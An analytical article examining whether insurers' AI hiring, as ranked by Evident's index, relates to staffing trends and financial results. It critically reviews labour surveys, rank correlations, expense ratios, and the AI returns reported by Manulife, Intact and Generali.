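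The evidence on junior jobs is also mixed. PwC found that entry-level vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI had "flatlined" across advanced economies. Sellers's article had a much gloomier subheading, "the bottom is already falling out". It cited a separate survey in which 64% of chief financial officers expected to shift away from junior roles, though this measures expectations rather than actual cuts. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the same publication that claims adjusting was among the routine jobs at real risk of displacement.

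In his September article, Sellers wrote that insurers had already cut back on hiring junior claims staff while keeping senior adjusters for complicated cases. Yet insurers surveyed in July said they were most likely to make entry-level hires in claims and operations. Both can be true because claims departments are large and have always trained beginners, so even after a sharp reduction they could still hire more of them than other departments do. Evident also found more insurers advertising internships and graduate jobs in AI. A graduate's chances at an insurer may now depend heavily on which department is hiring.

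### What insurers told Jacobson and Aon

The most detailed survey of insurers' hiring plans comes from The Jacobson Group and Aon, which have surveyed American insurers twice a year since 2009. Jacobson recruits staff for insurers and Aon advises them on pay and staffing, so the companies they survey are also potential customers.

The January 2026 survey covered companies with about 10% of the industry's employees. According to Insurance Journal, 77% of participants were property and casualty insurers, 19% were life and health insurers and 3% were reinsurers. The next survey ran from 6 to 26 July, according to The Jacobson Group's *Q3 2026 Insurance Labor Market Study Results to be Highlighted in Webinar* (2026).

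| Plans for the next 12 months | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add staff | 50% | 49% |
| Keep the same number | 43% | about 40% |
| Cut staff | 7% | 11% |

In January, 43% of insurers planned no change in staffing, the largest share in 15 years, according to The Jacobson Group's *Q1 2026 Insurance Labor Market Study Results Indicate Ongoing Stability* (2026). Referring to revenue forecasts, Blair said in August that many companies were hiring to replace people in key positions and bring in new talent, not to grow. In July, 78% of insurers expected higher revenue but only 49% planned to add staff, so many must expect to do more business with the people they have.

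In both surveys, insurers expected the most job growth in technology, underwriting and claims. This is the survey's best support for Evident's finding, but it is indirect, because "technology" includes people who maintain networks or run old policy databases, and the published results don't show how many of the jobs involve AI. In July, insurers also said that technology staff, actuaries and product managers had become slightly harder to recruit over the year, while recruitment had become easier in nine of the 12 job categories. Analytics was among the areas most likely to add experienced people, according to Risk & Insurance's *Insurers Plan Modest Hiring Growth As Actual Job Gains Fall Short* (2026). Either a rush to build AI teams or an ordinary programme of replacing old computer systems would produce this pattern.

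Automation was the most common reason for planned cuts in both surveys. In January, reorganisation and overstaffing came next, according to The Jacobson Group's *Study Reflects a Steady Insurance Talent Outlook for 2026* (2026), and companies cited both again in July. The July reasons come only from the 11% of surveyed companies that planned to cut staff. Automation also includes older software that moves data from one form to another, so companies that cite it don't necessarily mean AI.

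The survey's most useful feature is its comparison of insurers' hiring plans with the results. Property and casualty insurers planned to increase their staff by 1.42% between January 2025 and January 2026, but the increase was 0.81%, about two fifths less than planned. The industry as a whole planned an increase of 1.03% for the year to July 2026, but the result was 0.21%, about four fifths less than planned.

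In the year to July 2025, insurers' staff grew by more than they had planned, and they made fewer cuts than planned, according to The Jacobson Group's *Q3 2025 Insurance Labor Market Study Results Reflect Employment Growth* (2025). The plans seem to be honest guesses rather than exaggerations, but they were too low in one year and too high in the next, so they are a poor guide to actual hiring. The same caution applies to any survey in which companies say they intend to recruit people with AI skills, and few such surveys are followed up a year later with a count of how many were hired.

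### Why the survey shows growth and the payrolls show a fall

The Jacobson and Aon study puts growth in insurers' staff at 0.21% for the 12 months to July 2026. The Bureau's figures for the same months show staff falling by 1.7% at property and casualty insurers and by 4% at life and health insurers.

The mix of companies in the survey doesn't explain the difference. At the Bureau's rates, a group with the January survey's proportions of property and casualty insurers, life and health insurers and reinsurers would have lost about 2% of its staff. The companies that answered must therefore have done better than others of the same type. Insurers choose whether to take part, and one in the middle of large layoffs may not want to fill in a questionnaire about hiring.

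Company size probably matters too. According to Risk & Insurance, 62% of insurers with fewer than 300 employees planned in July to add staff, as did 59% of those with 300 to 1,000 employees, but only 28% of those with more than 1,000. The overall figure of 49% gives every company the same weight, so it can hide a fall in jobs. For example, if nine insurers with 200 employees each add ten people and one with 20,000 employees cuts 500, 90% of the companies have grown, but the group has lost 410 jobs.

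All of Evident's 30 insurers are large, with about 41,000 employees on average if its 2025 figures are right. The survey's 28% is therefore the relevant result, and it fits Evident's finding much better than the 49% does. Job market conditions for a small regional insurer could be the opposite of those for Allianz.

### How an AI team can grow inside a shrinking company

AI specialists are such a small part of an insurer's staff that their number can rise quickly while the total falls. In the July survey, turnover over 12 months was 10.8%, with 7.6% of employees leaving by choice and 3.2% involuntarily.

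Suppose an insurer has 10,000 employees, including 150 AI specialists. Specialists and other staff both leave at that rate, and the insurer fills every AI job from outside. The table shows how many people it has to hire for its AI staff to grow 32% while its total staff falls 2.2%.

| | Start of year | Left | Hired | End of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 150 | 16 | 64 | 198 |
| Other staff | 9,850 | 1,064 | 796 | 9,582 |
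| Total | 10,000 | 1,080 | 860 | 9,780 |

This company hires 860 people in a year when its workforce shrinks. It can shrink without more layoffs than usual by leaving 220 jobs empty. It ends the year with 48 more AI specialists and 268 fewer people in other jobs, but the table doesn't show whether the AI team made those jobs unnecessary. The insurer may have closed a branch office or sold a business.

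The low unemployment rate among insurance workers suggests that much of the real decline has happened in a similar way. The rate was 3.3% in July 2026 and 1.9% in October, while payrolls kept falling, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If insurers had mostly been laying people off, the rate should have risen, unless the people laid off quickly found other work or stopped looking. This is weak evidence, because monthly rates for a single industry vary a lot.

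The example also shows why it is hard to measure AI hiring from payroll figures. Without the 48 extra specialists, the company's staff would have fallen 2.7% instead of 2.2%. A merger or a mild storm season could just as easily cause a difference of half a percentage point. The payroll figures would look almost the same if Evident's 32% were far too high or too low.

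## Do insurers with more AI staff perform better? Rankings and financial results

Computer Weekly's headline is based on first-placed Allianz having 28% more AI specialists than second-placed AXA. But AXA came first the year before, in 2025, when Mousavizadeh and Ayles wrote that Allianz had the largest AI headcount of the 30 insurers. AXA then lost first place even though it rose from fourth to second on Talent. It fell sharply on Innovation, from first to seventh.

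A fair test would use all 30 insurers and a measure of success that doesn't count AI staff. Evident publishes each insurer's rank on every pillar, so anyone can check how closely the Talent rankings match those on the other pillars. Data on profits and costs has to come from other sources.

### What Evident scores

The index's 68 indicators fall under its four pillars as follows.

| Pillar | Weight | What it scores |
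|---|---|---|
| Talent | 45% | AI development and implementation staff; training, career development and hiring programmes |
| Innovation | 30% | AI research papers, patents, investments in AI companies, open-source work |
| Leadership | 15% | What the company and its top executives say publicly about AI |
| Transparency | 10% | Staff, processes and publications devoted to responsible AI |

An insurer can rise on the Talent pillar without hiring AI specialists, because the pillar covers both what Evident calls capability (the AI staff a company has) and development (its training and recruitment programmes). USAA, which insures American military families, ranks first on capability, 27th on development and fourth on Talent as a whole, according to Insurance Journal. AIG climbed 13 places to tenth on Talent, which Evident explained by saying that the company had "significantly stepped up its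 AI training programs".

Evident also measures the number of AI staff and their share of the workforce. Using the number favours big companies. An insurer with 2,000 AI specialists among 100,000 employees ranks above one with 400 among 10,000, although the smaller company has twice the share.

Evident argues that Talent deserves so much weight because AI can't spread through a company without people to build and install it. Mousavizadeh and Ayles wrote that "it's not possible to scale AI without the right people in place", and said they had seen this at banks. When Allianz announced its first place, it quoted Mousavizadeh as saying that talent and innovation together lead to practical use at scale, with more than 900 registered use cases as her example. Another, more practical argument for the weighting is that outsiders can see a company's staff much more easily than its internal software.

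The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the weight should be 45% or 20%. The McKinsey report *How AI will reshape the economics of insurance* points out that most insurers can get similar models and tools, and argues that they will differ in how fast their organisations put them to use. If so, people matter a great deal, but claims managers and underwriters may matter as much as data scientists. An insurer can also buy a finished tool from a supplier, whose engineers aren't counted in any insurer's headcount.

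### How closely Talent agrees with the rest of the index

Evident gives these positions for 2026, where 1 is best. Insurers with the same number are tied.

| Insurer | Overall | Talent | Innovation | Leadership | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| AXA | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Manulife | 3 | 6 | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| Zurich | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Liberty Mutual | 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
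| Intact Financial | 6 | 13 | 10 | 4 | 17 |
| Travelers | 7 | 9 | 23 | 5 | 7 |
| USAA | 8 | 4 | 11 | 26 | 13 |
| Allstate | 9 | 15 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| MassMutual | 10 | 16 | 3 | 18 | 12 |
| Munich Re | 11 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| Chubb | 12 | 3 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Aviva | 13 | 14 | 21 | 8 | 20 |
| Generali | 14 | 21 | 16 | 2 | 11 |
| Swiss Re | 15 | 12 | 18 | 17 | 9 |
| The Hartford | 16 | 8 | 26 | 15 | 18 |
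| Nationwide Mutual | 17 | 17 | 22 | 11 | 19 |
| Prudential Financial | 18 | 22 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| AIG | 19 | 10 | 25 | 12 | 25 |
| MetLife | 20 | 18 | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| Sun Life | 21 | 23 | 24 | 8 | 10 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 22 | 11 | 20 | 29 | 23 |
| New York Life | 23 | 24 | 9 | 22 | 21 |
| State Farm | 24 | 19 | 15 | 30 | 26 |
| Progressive | 25 | 27 | 14 | 16 | 27 |
| Northwestern Mutual | 26 | 28 | 12 | 24 | 15 |
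| Great-West Lifeco | 27 | 25 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Talanx | 28 | 26 | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| CNP Assurances | 29 | 29 | 27 | 23 | 22 |
| Aegon | 30 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 28 |

A rank correlation measures how far two such columns agree. It is 1 if they put the companies in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, take the difference *d* between each company's two ranks, square it, and add up the squares for all *n* companies:

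rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Across the 30 companies, the Spearman correlation between Talent rank and overall rank is 0.84. The squared differences between the two ranks add up to 712, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 712) ÷ (30 × (30² − 1)), or 1 − 4,272 ÷ 26,970. Berkshire Hathaway has the largest difference, at 11 places. It ranks 22nd overall and 11th on Talent, which accounts for 121 of the 712.

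That looks impressive, but the weights alone would produce most of it. Suppose the four pillars had nothing to do with one another and their scores were equally spread out. The correlation between Talent and the total score would then be Talent's weight divided by the square root of the sum of all four squared weights:

0.45 ÷ √(0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.45 ÷ 0.57 = 0.79

The rank correlation would be slightly lower. So even if an insurer's AI staffing were unrelated to its research, leadership or transparency, the index would still show a correlation of nearly 0.8 between Talent and "success".

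Comparing Talent with the other pillars, which Evident scores separately, avoids this problem. The last row of the next table ranks the insurers on everything except Talent. Evident doesn't publish the scores, so this ranking applies Evident's weights to the published ranks and is only approximate.

| Talent compared with | Sum of squared differences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rank | 712 | 0.84 |
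| Transparency | 2,122 | 0.53 |
| Leadership | 2,344 | 0.48 |
| Innovation | 2,904 | 0.35 |
| The other three pillars combined | 2,368 | 0.47 |

Insurers with strong AI teams tend to score better on the rest of the index, but the connection is moderate. Transparency correlates most strongly with Talent, partly because it also counts staff, specifically those who work on responsible AI. The correlation with Innovation is the weakest. Even if there were no connection, 30 companies would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in 18. Munich Re, for example, ranks second on Innovation but 20th on Talent, while The Hartford ranks eighth on Talent but 26th on Innovation.

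The Innovation result also depends heavily on four companies, Great-West Lifeco, Talanx, CNP Assurances and Aegon, which are near the bottom on both pillars. Without them, the correlation falls from 0.35 to 0.06. Removing companies that do badly on both measures is bound to lower the correlation, so this comparison makes the link look weaker than it is. Still, among the other 26 insurers, Talent rank barely predicts Innovation rank.

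Company size could explain some of the agreement that remains. A bigger insurer can employ more AI specialists, publish more papers, file more patents and invest in more start-ups, even if it is no better at using AI than a smaller one.

### Whether the leaders are pulling away

Evident's index found in 2026 that the gap between Allianz and AXA and the rest of the industry "is narrowing", because the capabilities that once set the two apart have spread. If AI staff gave insurers a growing advantage, the leaders should be moving further ahead. Sellers reported, however, that the same index had found a gap "not closing" but "beginning to calcify", with early movers pulling further ahead.

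Readers can't check which is right because Evident published only ranks for 2026, and ranks don't show how far apart the insurers are. The 2025 scores did show the gaps, with AXA at 63 points, Allianz at 61.5 and the other 28 insurers averaging 35.5, according to Risk & Insurance.

The order of insurers is stable. The 2025 and 2026 overall rankings have a correlation of 0.92, and the bottom four insurers are in the same places. Sellers may have had this stability in mind, or the fact that five insurers (Allianz, AXA, Manulife, Travelers and Zurich) account for 48% of the well-documented use cases. But the gap can shrink while the order stays the same, and the number of insurers reporting a result from at least one use case rose from 12 to 20 in a year. Evident's account is safer to rely on because Evident has the scores.

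### The 2025 finding on expense ratios

Evident has directly linked its scores to insurers' accounts in one finding. Among the 22 publicly traded insurers in the 2025 index, higher AI scores correlated with falling expense ratios, Risk & Insurance reported. Mousavizadeh and Ayles go beyond this correlation and make a causal claim that insurers used AI to lower the ratio.

Neither account gives the strength of the correlation or the years it covers, and neither mentions any adjustment for differences between companies. With only 22 insurers, a correlation below about 0.42 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

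By looking at changes in the expense ratio, Evident avoids some of the problems with comparing levels, which depend heavily on how a company sells its policies. McKinsey found that P&C insurers selling through several channels have cost ratios at least 30% higher than those selling only directly to customers, almost entirely because of sales and distribution costs. Someone comparing levels could easily attribute an insurer's low expenses to good AI when they come from selling without agents.

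But comparing changes is also a problem, because the 22 companies sell different kinds of insurance. P&C insurers, which scored well above life insurers in the 2025 index, also raised their prices sharply after 2020, and that by itself lowers an expense ratio. Life insurers can't reprice their existing long-term contracts in the same way. So higher AI scores could go with falling expense ratios even if AI saved no money. Comparing P&C insurers only with one another would avoid this problem but leave very few companies.

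The sample also leaves out eight insurers, including USAA, which has no publicly traded shares. USAA ranked first on Talent that year, with nearly one in 20 of its employees working in AI.

Lower costs could also lead to more AI hiring, since an insurer that has already cut its costs has more money for AI staff. A management team that is good at controlling costs may also be quick to adopt new technology. Evident's view has some support from the chief executive of Travelers, Alan Schnitzer, who said that automation and AI had been "meaningful contributors" to the company's improved expense ratio, though he didn't separate AI from older automation.

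Expense ratios do not appear in any of the ten key findings that Evident published in 2026. Evident now pays more attention to whether insurers report results from their AI. One version of its methodology scores "Outcomes" under Leadership, and Insurance Journal quotes Evident as saying that its inquiry "increasingly focuses" on how insurers report use cases and their estimated business impact. This is sensible for a measure of maturity, but it creates a new circularity. If insurers earn points for announcing returns, a later finding that high scorers announce higher returns would prove very little.

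### Price rises, rent and advertising

Expense ratios have fallen across the American property and casualty industry, so it is harder to credit a fall at any one insurer to its AI team. The credit rating agency AM Best reported in January 2026 that the industry's ratio dropped from 27.7% in 2014 to 25.3% in 2024. It attributed the drop to "increased digitalization, and the use of automation and advanced technologies" (Carrier Management, 2026).

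AI's role in the 2.4-point fall is less obvious when the fall is broken down. According to AM Best's *Lower U.S. Property/Casualty Insurer Expenses Boost Segment’s Underwriting Results*, 1.9 points came from "other acquisition expenses", the costs of winning business apart from commissions, and 0.5 from general expenses. AM Best linked the 1.9-point drop to remote work, because insurers whose staff work from home spend proportionally less on rent.

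Premiums are an even simpler explanation. The next table uses figures from the NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), an annual review by the association of American state insurance regulators.

| US P&C industry | 2016 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net premiums written, $ billion | 538 | 659 | 863 | 977 |
| Underwriting expenses, $ billion | 149 | 180 | 215 | 252 |
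| Expense ratio | 27.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 25.8% |

Between 2020 and 2023, insurers' expenses rose by 19%, but the expense ratio fell because premiums rose by 31%. The regulators describe "aggressive rate increases" in recent years, as insurers tried to keep up with inflation and natural disasters.

From 2023 to 2025 the ratio went back up by almost a point, as premiums grew by 13% and expenses by 17%. Insurers were installing generative AI in those years, but this doesn't show that AI raised their costs, because their advertising spending also swung sharply. AM Best notes that some car insurers cut advertising in 2022 and 2023, when they were losing money, and that advertising spending then jumped 60% in 2024 as profits recovered. If AI produced large savings from 2023 to 2025, other costs more than cancelled them out.

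McKinsey describes a similar pattern over a longer period. The average P&C expense ratio has stayed between 27% and 32% since 2005, although technology raised labour productivity by 14%. Rising IT costs, compliance work and the complexity of adding new software to old systems offset the gains. AI specialists are also an IT cost, usually a high one. McKinsey expects AI to do better than earlier technology because it can reduce costs in underwriting, claims and service at the same time. It also expects large insurers to benefit most because they can spread the initial investment over more premiums. If that is right, large insurers will have both more AI staff and lower expense ratios, and a simple comparison of the two will overstate what the staff contribute.

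### Morgan Stanley's forecast

In the same week as AM Best's report, the investment bank Morgan Stanley projected that expense ratios across the 16 P&C insurers it studied would be 28.5% in 2030 with AI and 30.5% without it. It estimated that AI would raise their operating income that year by $9.3 billion, or 11%.

To make the estimate, Morgan Stanley took data from the AI company Anthropic on how much of each task AI agents could automate, matched the tasks to insurance jobs, and used job advertisements to estimate how many people each insurer has in each job. It then multiplied the results by salaries. In one example, AI can automate 21% of an insurance sales agent's work. The average agent earns about $82,000, so the potential saving is about $17,000 a year per agent. Across the insurers' whole workforces, the average automation rate is 21.6%.

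The gains projected by Morgan Stanley's model don't depend on how many AI specialists an insurer employs. A company with many expensive employees doing automatable work has more to gain than a lean one, regardless of who installs the software. Morgan Stanley named Chubb among the insurers likely to gain the most in operating margin, but because of its workforce and finances rather than its high Talent rank. The model assumes insurers will achieve all the potential savings within five years. McKinsey's account of past savings being lost to other costs suggests this is optimistic, though AI agents may become able to automate more than Morgan Stanley assumed.

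Morgan Stanley forecast that AI would lower insurers' operating margins in 2026 and not raise them until later in the decade. It estimated potential savings of more than $6 billion for 2026, but expected only 10% of them, about $600 million, to reach operating earnings. Insurers would meanwhile spend $3 billion on implementing AI, leaving them $2.4 billion worse off. Their average operating margin would be 14.7%, compared with 15.2% without AI.

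A company that hires many AI specialists may have weaker results for a few years even if the investment eventually pays off, so comparing this year's staff with this year's profits could miss a real benefit. For the same reason, good results in 2025 are unlikely to come from AI specialists who joined in 2025 or 2026.

### Chubb and Progressive

Combined ratios are a better test of whether AI helps insurers price and choose risks. Chubb and Progressive, two American insurers with very different Talent ranks, both had good combined ratios in 2025. The figures below come from Chubb's annual results (Chubb, 2026) and Insurance Journal's report on Progressive.

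| | Chubb | Progressive |
|---|---|---|
| Talent rank, 2025 edition | 8 | 27 |
| Talent rank, 2026 edition | 3 | 27 |
| Overall rank, 2026 edition | 12 | 25 |
| Combined ratio, 2025 | 85.7% (P&C only) | 87.4% |
| Growth in net premiums written, 2025 | 5.4% (P&C only) | 12% |
| Net income, 2025 | $10.3 billion | about $11.3 billion |

Chubb's combined ratio was a company record. Progressive ranked 24 places lower on Talent, but its combined ratio was only 1.7 points worse and it grew more than twice as fast. Both companies' ratios were far better than the American P&C industry's 92.9%.

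Progressive has excellent underwriting results despite placing near the bottom of Evident's Talent ranking. But two companies are too few to disprove a correlation, or, in the case of Allianz and AXA, to establish one.

Progressive does use AI in its business. The number of customers using its photo-based damage estimates has grown by 82% a year on average since 2016, according to Mousavizadeh and Ayles. Progressive ranks 14th on Innovation, three places above Chubb. If the index left out Talent, Progressive would also rank above Chubb overall, at about 18th to Chubb's 22nd. A fairly small team may have built its AI, or Evident's count may miss many of its specialists because of their job titles or online profiles.

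The two companies also sell different kinds of insurance, with Progressive mainly insuring cars and Chubb mainly insuring businesses. In 2025 the combined ratio for American personal insurance, which covers households, was 89.1%, according to the NAIC. Personal insurance makes up roughly half the market, so the ratio for commercial insurance must have been around 96% or 97%. By this rough estimate, Chubb beat its own market by about 11 points, while Progressive beat its own by less than two. Chubb looks much better in this comparison, although its results also include business outside the US.

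Even Chubb's larger lead may not have come from AI. The company ranked eighth on Talent in 2025 and reached third only in June 2026, after the year in question had ended. Hurricane-related claims also fell by nearly 90% in 2025, and Verisk's *Limited catastrophe impacts supported P&C underwriting profitability* (2026) attributes the industry's strong year more to low catastrophe losses than to any fundamental change in risk. Insurers that cover a lot of commercial property would have gained more from this than car insurers did.

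Car insurers had already benefited from the price cycle, in which the industry regularly raises prices after losses and cuts them to compete for customers when profits are good. The combined ratio for American car insurance improved from 112% in 2022 to 92% in 2025, after several years of double-digit price increases and stricter selection of customers, according to BCG's *Soft Rates and Big Risks Reshape the US P&C Market*. That 20-point improvement is nearly 12 times the difference between Chubb and Progressive.

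### WTW's six-point gap

The strongest-looking evidence that AI improves insurers' financial results comes from a survey by WTW, an insurance broker and consultancy, of senior analytics, actuarial and strategy executives at 59 P&C insurers in the US and Canada (Musselwhite, 2026). Insurers with more sophisticated analytics had combined ratios six percentage points lower between 2022 and 2024 than slower adopters, and their premiums grew three points faster. For an insurer with $1 billion in premiums, six points is $60 million a year.

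This is better evidence than the Evident ranking because it compares companies' financial results and covers three years instead of one. The link is also plausible. Repair costs rose quickly in this period, and an insurer with good pricing models would have noticed sooner and charged the right customers more. The faster premium growth fits this explanation, since an insurer that only turned away risky customers should have grown more slowly. However, higher prices also increase total premiums, so growth alone doesn't show that the insurers were winning customers.

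WTW measured insurers' use of analytics, not how many AI staff they had. Nearly 80% of the insurers used risk-pricing models such as generalised linear models, according to *WTW Survey Highlights Growing AI and Analytics Adoption by Insurers* (2026). These are statistical formulas that actuaries used long before the current wave of AI. Newer applications were much less common. According to Carrier Management (2026), 33% of the insurers used advanced analytics to detect fraud in claims, and only 16% used AI to assist human underwriters. If better analytics did produce the six points, most of them probably came from pricing models and actuaries rather than from the AI specialists that Evident counts.

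Size is a serious difficulty, because larger insurers made more use of advanced analytics. They can also spread their fixed costs and their risks more widely. Suppose that large insurers have an average combined ratio of 94% and small ones 102%, and that analytics makes no difference to either. If 85% of the advanced group are large but only 10% of the slower group are, the averages are:

- Advanced group: 0.85 × 94 + 0.15 × 102 = 95.2%
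- Slower group: 0.10 × 94 + 0.90 × 102 = 101.2%

In this example, the gap is six points even though analytics has no effect. The numbers are invented, and the real split between the groups may be less extreme. WTW could rule out the possibility that its gap arose this way by comparing insurers of similar size.

The line of business probably biases the result the other way. Car and home insurers were further ahead with analytics than specialists in unusual commercial risks, but car insurance did badly at the start of the period, with a combined ratio of 112% in 2022 compared with 102.5% for the whole P&C industry. If the advanced group contained more car insurers, this should have made its results look worse, so the true advantage of better analytics among similar companies could be larger than it appears. But small specialist insurers may have had bad years for other reasons, and with only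 59 companies split into groups, a few companies can move a group's average by several points.

WTW also has a commercial interest in the answer. Laura Doddington, who works in its Insurance Consulting and Technology business, commented on the results and said that advanced analytics was becoming an "essential requirement". The figures could still be sound, but this interest makes it more important to know how WTW divided the companies.

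Reverse causation may matter most. An insurer with a combined ratio of 92% has money for data scientists and new software, while one at 104% is losing money on underwriting and may have to freeze hiring. McKinsey's *Global Insurance Report 2025* also found that the clear leaders among 25 large commercial insurers kept their advantage over a decade. Some of WTW's advanced group may therefore have been more profitable than their rivals before they adopted the analytics. WTW could check this by comparing the two groups' combined ratios from before adoption.

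## What individual insurers report about staffing and returns

An insurer knows far more about its own AI projects than outsiders do, including what a claims tool cost and how long claims took before and after it was introduced. Few insurers publish such results for the company as a whole. Of the 30 insurers in Evident's index, only three have estimated what AI is worth to them: Manulife, the Italian composite insurer Generali, and the Canadian property and casualty insurer Intact Financial.

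| | Manulife | Intact | Generali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value so far | C$300 million by the end of 2025 | Over C$200 million a year | €100 million in 2025 |
| Target | Over C$1 billion by 2027 | Over C$500 million a year by 2030 | Over €350 million by 2027 |
| Description of the value | Lower expenses, extra revenue, less fraud and "growth absorption" | Recurring annual benefits from its AI models | "Bottom-line run-rate impact" |
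| Talent rank, 2026 | 6 | 13 | 21 |

Manulife and Intact describe only benefits and do not say whether they subtracted what they spend on AI staff, software and computing. Generali's term "bottom-line" suggests an effect on profit after costs, but companies also use it loosely for any saving.

### What Manulife counts

Manulife's website lists four components of the value of AI: "realized run-rate expense reductions", extra revenue from AI-powered work, less fraud, and growth absorption. Only part of this value adds to the year's profit.

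A run-rate projects the current pace over a full year. If a tool starts saving C$1 million a month in December, the run-rate saving is C$12 million, but that year's profit rises by only C$1 million. Extra revenue is not all profit either, because an insurer pays claims and commissions out of it. Growth absorption usually means handling more business without hiring more people. Suppose a call centre with 100 staff takes 10% more calls after it installs a tool that summarises them. The company can count as savings the ten extra salaries it would otherwise have paid, although its wage bill has not changed.

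It is also unclear whether the C$300 million is one year's value or a running total. In an August press release, Manulife (2026) described it both as "generated in 2025" and as the cumulative value up to the end of that year. Both descriptions can be right if the company started counting in January 2025.

Manulife's C$1 billion target is harder to reach if it is an annual figure than if it is a running total. On the *MFC Q4 2025 Earnings Call* in February, the company said it had already achieved 30% of the target, which suggests a running total. In that case, it has about C$700 million to go, or C$350 million a year in 2026 and 2027, only slightly more than in 2025. If the target is annual, the yearly value has to more than triple in two years.

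Manulife's *Management's Discussion and Analysis* for 2025 reports net income of C$5.57 billion and core earnings of C$7.52 billion. Core earnings exclude items such as market swings. The C$300 million equals 5.4% of net income or 4% of core earnings.

Manulife's core earnings rose by C$339 million in 2025, so if AI's whole C$300 million effect was new that year and reached profit, it would account for almost nine-tenths of the increase. Yet Manulife attributes the increase to higher fund-management fees, cost control, tax and insurance results, among other things, without mentioning AI. Some of AI's effect may be included in those items, especially cost control. Much of the rest may be value that never appears in the accounts as a gain, such as avoided salaries.

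Savings could also be too small to show up in Manulife's overall figures. In March, Manulife (2026) said it expected roughly a fifth of the C$1 billion to come from improved efficiency. A fifth of C$300 million is C$60 million, less than 1% of the company's C$7.1 billion in core expenses. Its expense efficiency ratio, which compares costs with earnings, was 44.8% in both 2024 and 2025.

Manulife has been more informative about its wider digital programme, which includes AI. It put the programme's benefits at over C$600 million in 2024 and expected a threefold return on its investment over five years. That return is more useful to investors than the AI figure because it compares benefits with spending.

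### Intact and Generali

News reports differ on whether Intact's C$200 million benefit from AI is annual or a ten-year total. According to Insurance Institute's *AI disrupted UK's personal lines distribution* (2026), Intact's AI investments over the past decade had generated "north of $200 million", which sounds cumulative. But Coverager's *Intact scales AI, targets specialty growth*, a summary of the company's annual report, gives it as an annual benefit. So does Insurance Business' *Risk-based pricing and AI will decide P&C winners in climate change era*, which reports on the chief executive's letter to shareholders. The annual reading is almost certainly right, and relying on the other would greatly underestimate the return.

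Intact seems to get most of the value from choosing and pricing risks. Machine learning supports over 90% of its pricing for Canadian households and 60% for Canadian businesses. Intact said in November that about C$150 million of its annual AI returns came from pricing and risk analysis (Balakrishnan, 2026, *Manulife and Intact buck a global trend by reporting AI returns*). This may have been its entire estimate at the time, since Intact later raised its 2025 figure by 33% to the present C$200 million (Evident press release, printed by Insurance Edge), which implies a previous total of about C$150 million.

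Better pricing may be worth more than faster paperwork, but its value is harder to measure. An insurer can time how long staff take to process a form, but to value a pricing model it has to estimate which customers it would have accepted under the old model, what they would have paid and what they would have claimed.

Costs could take up much of Intact's benefit. The company has invested over C$500 million in technology, and more than 600 data scientists, actuaries and engineers support its nearly 600 models. A benefit of C$200 million a year works out to about C$330,000 for each of 600 people. That is probably more than their average pay, but it would also have to cover computing, software and the time underwriters spend learning new systems.

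AI is unlikely to be the main reason for Intact's recent profit growth. Profit rose 46% in 2025, according to the Insurance Portal headline *Intact posts 46 per cent increase in profits in 2025*. Even if the entire C$200 million had been new that year, it would account for a 46% rise only if Intact had earned about C$435 million the year before, and its distribution businesses alone had brought in about C$525 million. Milder weather, which reduced demand for the company's building restoration subsidiary, probably also helped profit by reducing claims.

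Generali's estimate is the smallest relative to profit. It reported a record operating profit of €7.3 billion for 2024, so the €100 million estimate is about 1.4% of that and the €350 million target is about 4.8%. The €100 million is a run-rate, so the amount in the 2025 accounts was probably lower. Generali's *AI & Data-Driven Excellence* describes plans to expand 16 AI systems across pricing, underwriting, claims and operations, but does not break down the value by system.

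### Why "over $1bn" is a poor total

In its press release, Evident converted the three companies' figures to US dollars and put their total at "over $1bn in projected value". The projections add up to nearly $1.5 billion.

| US$ million | Reported for 2025 | Projected | Target date | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manulife | 217 | 723 | End of 2027 | 506 |
| Generali | 116 | 407 | 2027 | 291 |
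| Intact | 145 | 361 | 2030 | 216 |
| Total | 478 | 1,491 | – | 1,013 |

The increase over 2025 is $1,013 million, so Evident may have meant the value still to come. Either way, the total combines targets for 2027 with one for 2030, and probably combines annual amounts with a running total.

If Intact's annual benefit rises in equal steps from C$200 million in 2025 to C$500 million in 2030, it adds up to C$1.9 billion over the five years after 2025 (C$260 million, C$320 million, C$380 million, C$440 million and C$500 million). Counted this way, Intact's projection is nearly twice Manulife's C$1 billion, but in Evident's total it is only half of Manulife's.

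A fairer total would use the same year for all three insurers. Again assuming equal steps, the benefit in 2027 would be C$320 million (about $230 million) at Intact and $407 million at Generali. Manulife's would be about $250 million if its target is a running total, and $723 million if it is annual. The total for 2027 would therefore be about $0.9 billion or $1.4 billion, depending on which reading of Manulife's target is right. Either total would still mix different measures, because Manulife's figure includes extra revenue and avoided salaries, while it is unclear what Generali means by "the bottom line".

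### Returns and AI staff

The three companies that publish returns rank 6th, 13th and 21st on Talent, the pillar for AI staffing. Their average rank is about 13th, a little better than the middle of the table. None of the top five on that pillar (Allianz, AXA, Chubb, USAA and Liberty Mutual) has published a company-wide return.

Manulife, Generali and Intact do much better on the Leadership pillar, ranking first, second and fourth. This is partly circular, since publishing a return probably earns an insurer points on that pillar.

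Manulife offers the best case for a link between hiring and returns. According to Evident, Manulife's AI headcount grew 41% in a year, compared with 32% for all 30 insurers. But in June, Manulife (2026) said it had achieved the C$300 million by the end of 2025, so anyone who joined in 2026 could not have contributed to it. Good early results may have persuaded the company to hire more people.

Coverager described a group of Intact employees as data scientists, actuaries and engineers, while Insurance Business called the same group "more than 600 AI specialists". Actuaries were pricing insurance long before machine learning. Some of Intact's actuaries now build AI models, but a count that includes all of them is not comparable with one limited to AI jobs.

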